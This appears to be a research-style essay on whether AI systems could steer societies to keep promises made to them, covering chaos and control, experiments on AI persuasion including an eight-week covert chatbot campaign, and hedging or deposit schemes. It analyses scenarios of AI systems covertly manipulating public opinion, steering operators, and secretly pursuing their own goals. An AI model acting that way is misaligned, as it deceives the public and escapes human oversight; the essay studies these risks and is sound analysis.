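τ ≤ (1/λ) ln(Δ/m).

The right-hand side is the horizon of a forecast that starts with an error of m. A controller therefore needs forecasts that reach only as far as its next correction, however distant the final date is. In the earlier parliament example, where errors double every month, a forecast lasted about ten months. A system that could fully correct that parliament's course every nine months would need 40 corrections to protect a payment due in 30 years, but it would never have to forecast more than nine months ahead.

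In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader pointed out to Heninger that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for each other. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds without control, but fast controllers can hold it without being especially sophisticated. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which rapid vibration can keep upright.

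### Does chaos make steering easier?

The same reader also argued that the instability that makes a system hard to predict makes it possible to control with small actions. If a flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, there must also be a place where a flap could stop one.

Simulations partly support this. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested small adjustments on a simple chaotic model whose state moves around one of two "wings" and switches between them unpredictably. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a related method that kept the model in one wing. The method needed only tiny pushes when it predicted far ahead, because the system amplified them, but it needed larger pushes when it predicted less far ahead.

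Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tried this method on a simulated tropical cyclone in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. Every hour, their controller received slightly inaccurate measurements from a dense grid, ran 100 forecasts one hour ahead, and chose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. Over 72 hours, this weakened the storm in five of six versions of the experiment, failing only in the version that restricted the controller to the smallest interventions. Some of the successful interventions might cover less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, but they would have to cut evaporation there by roughly 25% to 50%. The researchers do not claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone, and they write that unpredictable systems are generally difficult to control.

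### What a controller needs

A push helps only if the controller knows which way it will move the system. Sawada and colleagues gave their controller the same weather model that produced the storm, but nobody has an equivalent model of a society. A campaign meant to reduce opposition to a payment might increase it instead, and in a chaotic system that error would grow like any other.

According to AI Impacts, the controller must also stay in contact with what it controls and be able to send signals of the same kind as the disturbances, faster than the errors grow. If chaos in the brain amplified disturbances from the scale of single atoms, nobody could fully control a person without acting on individual atoms inside their head. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) dismisses as ridiculous the story of a confined AI that makes one remark to its operator and so sets off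 a long chain of events ending in its victory, because no intelligence could predict the whole chain. The argument is convincing for a single remark, but much less so for a system that talks to millions of people every day and sees how they respond.

People are also harder to steer than poles or storms because they have aims of their own. Suppose that each month an AI system's campaign raises support for a payment by one point, and opponents then undo half of the total shift. After many months, the campaign has gained only one point, and even that soon disappears if the campaign stops. The institutions that protect a promise by correcting errors can cancel an outsider's small pushes in the same way. If a society is so delicately balanced that a small push from an AI system could redirect it, so could a small push from a newspaper, a rival AI system or a member of parliament who changes their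 mind.

### How far AI systems have moved people

The strongest evidence that AI can influence people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a human persuader. In three of them, the conversations were about British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters, including four world champions. After coaching, the debaters moved opinions by just under 10 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

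The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed. This restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

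Most of the influence on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A system that wanted to protect a payment due in 20 years would therefore have to keep persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

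Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to repeated small corrections. They randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters from three American states to three groups, all of which used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

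The eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The one open conversation changed it by 21 points. The open conversation also had a larger effect on a broader measure that combined three questions, about ten times that of the covert argument.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people whose earlier conversations had more openings were no more persuaded, so a lack of openings can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark is presumably much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and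 were less willing to keep using it.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, and such effects fade. The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. But it may overstate it in other ways, because they chose a subject on which few people have firm views and paid participants to use the chatbot regularly.

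Neither study shows whether an AI system could steer a whole society. Both measured changes in individuals, without a rival campaign answering the AI's arguments or journalists exposing it. They also didn't measure whether a parliament changed its vote, or whether persuaded people went on to persuade their friends, which could make the effect larger.

A small shift could matter in a close referendum. In the earlier example, a forecast of 51% yes with a typical error of 2 points gave yes a 69% chance of winning. A one-point shift toward yes among all voters would raise that chance to 84%, or to 75% if it occurred among only a third of them. But an opposing campaign with an equally persuasive AI system might cancel the gain.

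### Three responses to a doubtful promise

Besides persuading voters, a modeler that doubts people will keep a promise can hedge, change their incentives, or do without the promise. Suppose an AI system gains G if people keep a promise and loses 9G if they break it. To break even, it needs a 90% chance that they will keep it.

Hedging limits the damage from a breach. The system could split the deal into ten equal parts and deliver each part only after people have paid for the one before. If they default on the first payment, it loses 0.9G instead of 9G. If they default later, its earlier gains make up for some or all of the loss. For people who will either pay every time or default at once, the required probability falls from 90% to

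0.9/(1 + 0.9), or about 47%.

Splitting a deal into instalments also means the system doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. Millner and Heyen (2021) showed in *Prediction* that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones when people can adjust their decisions over time. The American Economic Association's summary contrasts this with farmers, who can't change their choice of crop if the weather turns out badly. Some deals are like the farmer's choice because they can't be split into instalments. An AI system can hand over safety research in ten parts, but it can reveal only once that it has been secretly pursuing its own goals.

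Insurance against a breach doesn't change a deal's average result if the premium is fair, meaning that it equals the chance of a breach times the payout. A policy helps a risk-averse system by reducing its risk, but it can't make a deal that loses on average profitable unless the insurer underestimates the danger.

Changing incentives leaves the required probability at 90% but makes people more likely to keep the promise. Suppose a future government's gain from breaking it is equally likely to be any amount up to 100 million dollars, and the government breaks it whenever that gain exceeds the deposit it would forfeit. With a deposit of 70 million dollars, there is a 70% chance that the government keeps the promise. With 95 million, the chance is 95%. Setting the deposit requires knowing how large the gain could become, but not which party will be in office. The LessWrong reader made a similar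 point about hurricanes. A government could change taxes and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people live on exposed coasts, instead of trying to predict or divert the storms.

But a majority that wants to break the promise may also try to seize the deposit, so the system still has to forecast whether the courts and the trustees who hold the deposit will protect it.

Doing without the promise can remove the need for a forecast altogether. Suppose the system has a certain alternative worth A, such as a smaller payment now. Relying on the promise is then better only if

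p > (L + A)/(G + L),

where p is the probability that people keep it and L is the loss if they don't. With L at 9G and an alternative worth half of G, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. If the alternative is worth at least as much as the kept promise, no probability is high enough, and the system has no reason to study the society at all. A superintelligence with many ways to get what it wants might therefore ignore human promises even if it could forecast them well.

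### Is a steered promise still a promise?

One test of whether a system is relying on people's word is whether they would still pay if it lost contact with them. A deposit they had agreed to would still give them a reason to pay, just as courts give people a reason to honour ordinary contracts, so the system would be relying on people and their institutions. But if they would pay only while the system kept influencing public opinion, it would be relying on its own influence. A system with that much influence could probably get the payment without any promise.

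The AI systems that most need human promises are also the least able to steer society. Redwood Research proposes deals with systems that are too weak to take over, and their developers may have switched them off long before the payment is due. Steering is impossible by definition in acausal trade, where two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. AI Impacts notes that each must predict the other well enough to know that it will follow through.

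Covert steering also puts the promise at risk. People who discovered that an AI system had manipulated them into paying would have a good reason to stop. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users became more suspicious of a chatbot even though it had barely changed their minds.
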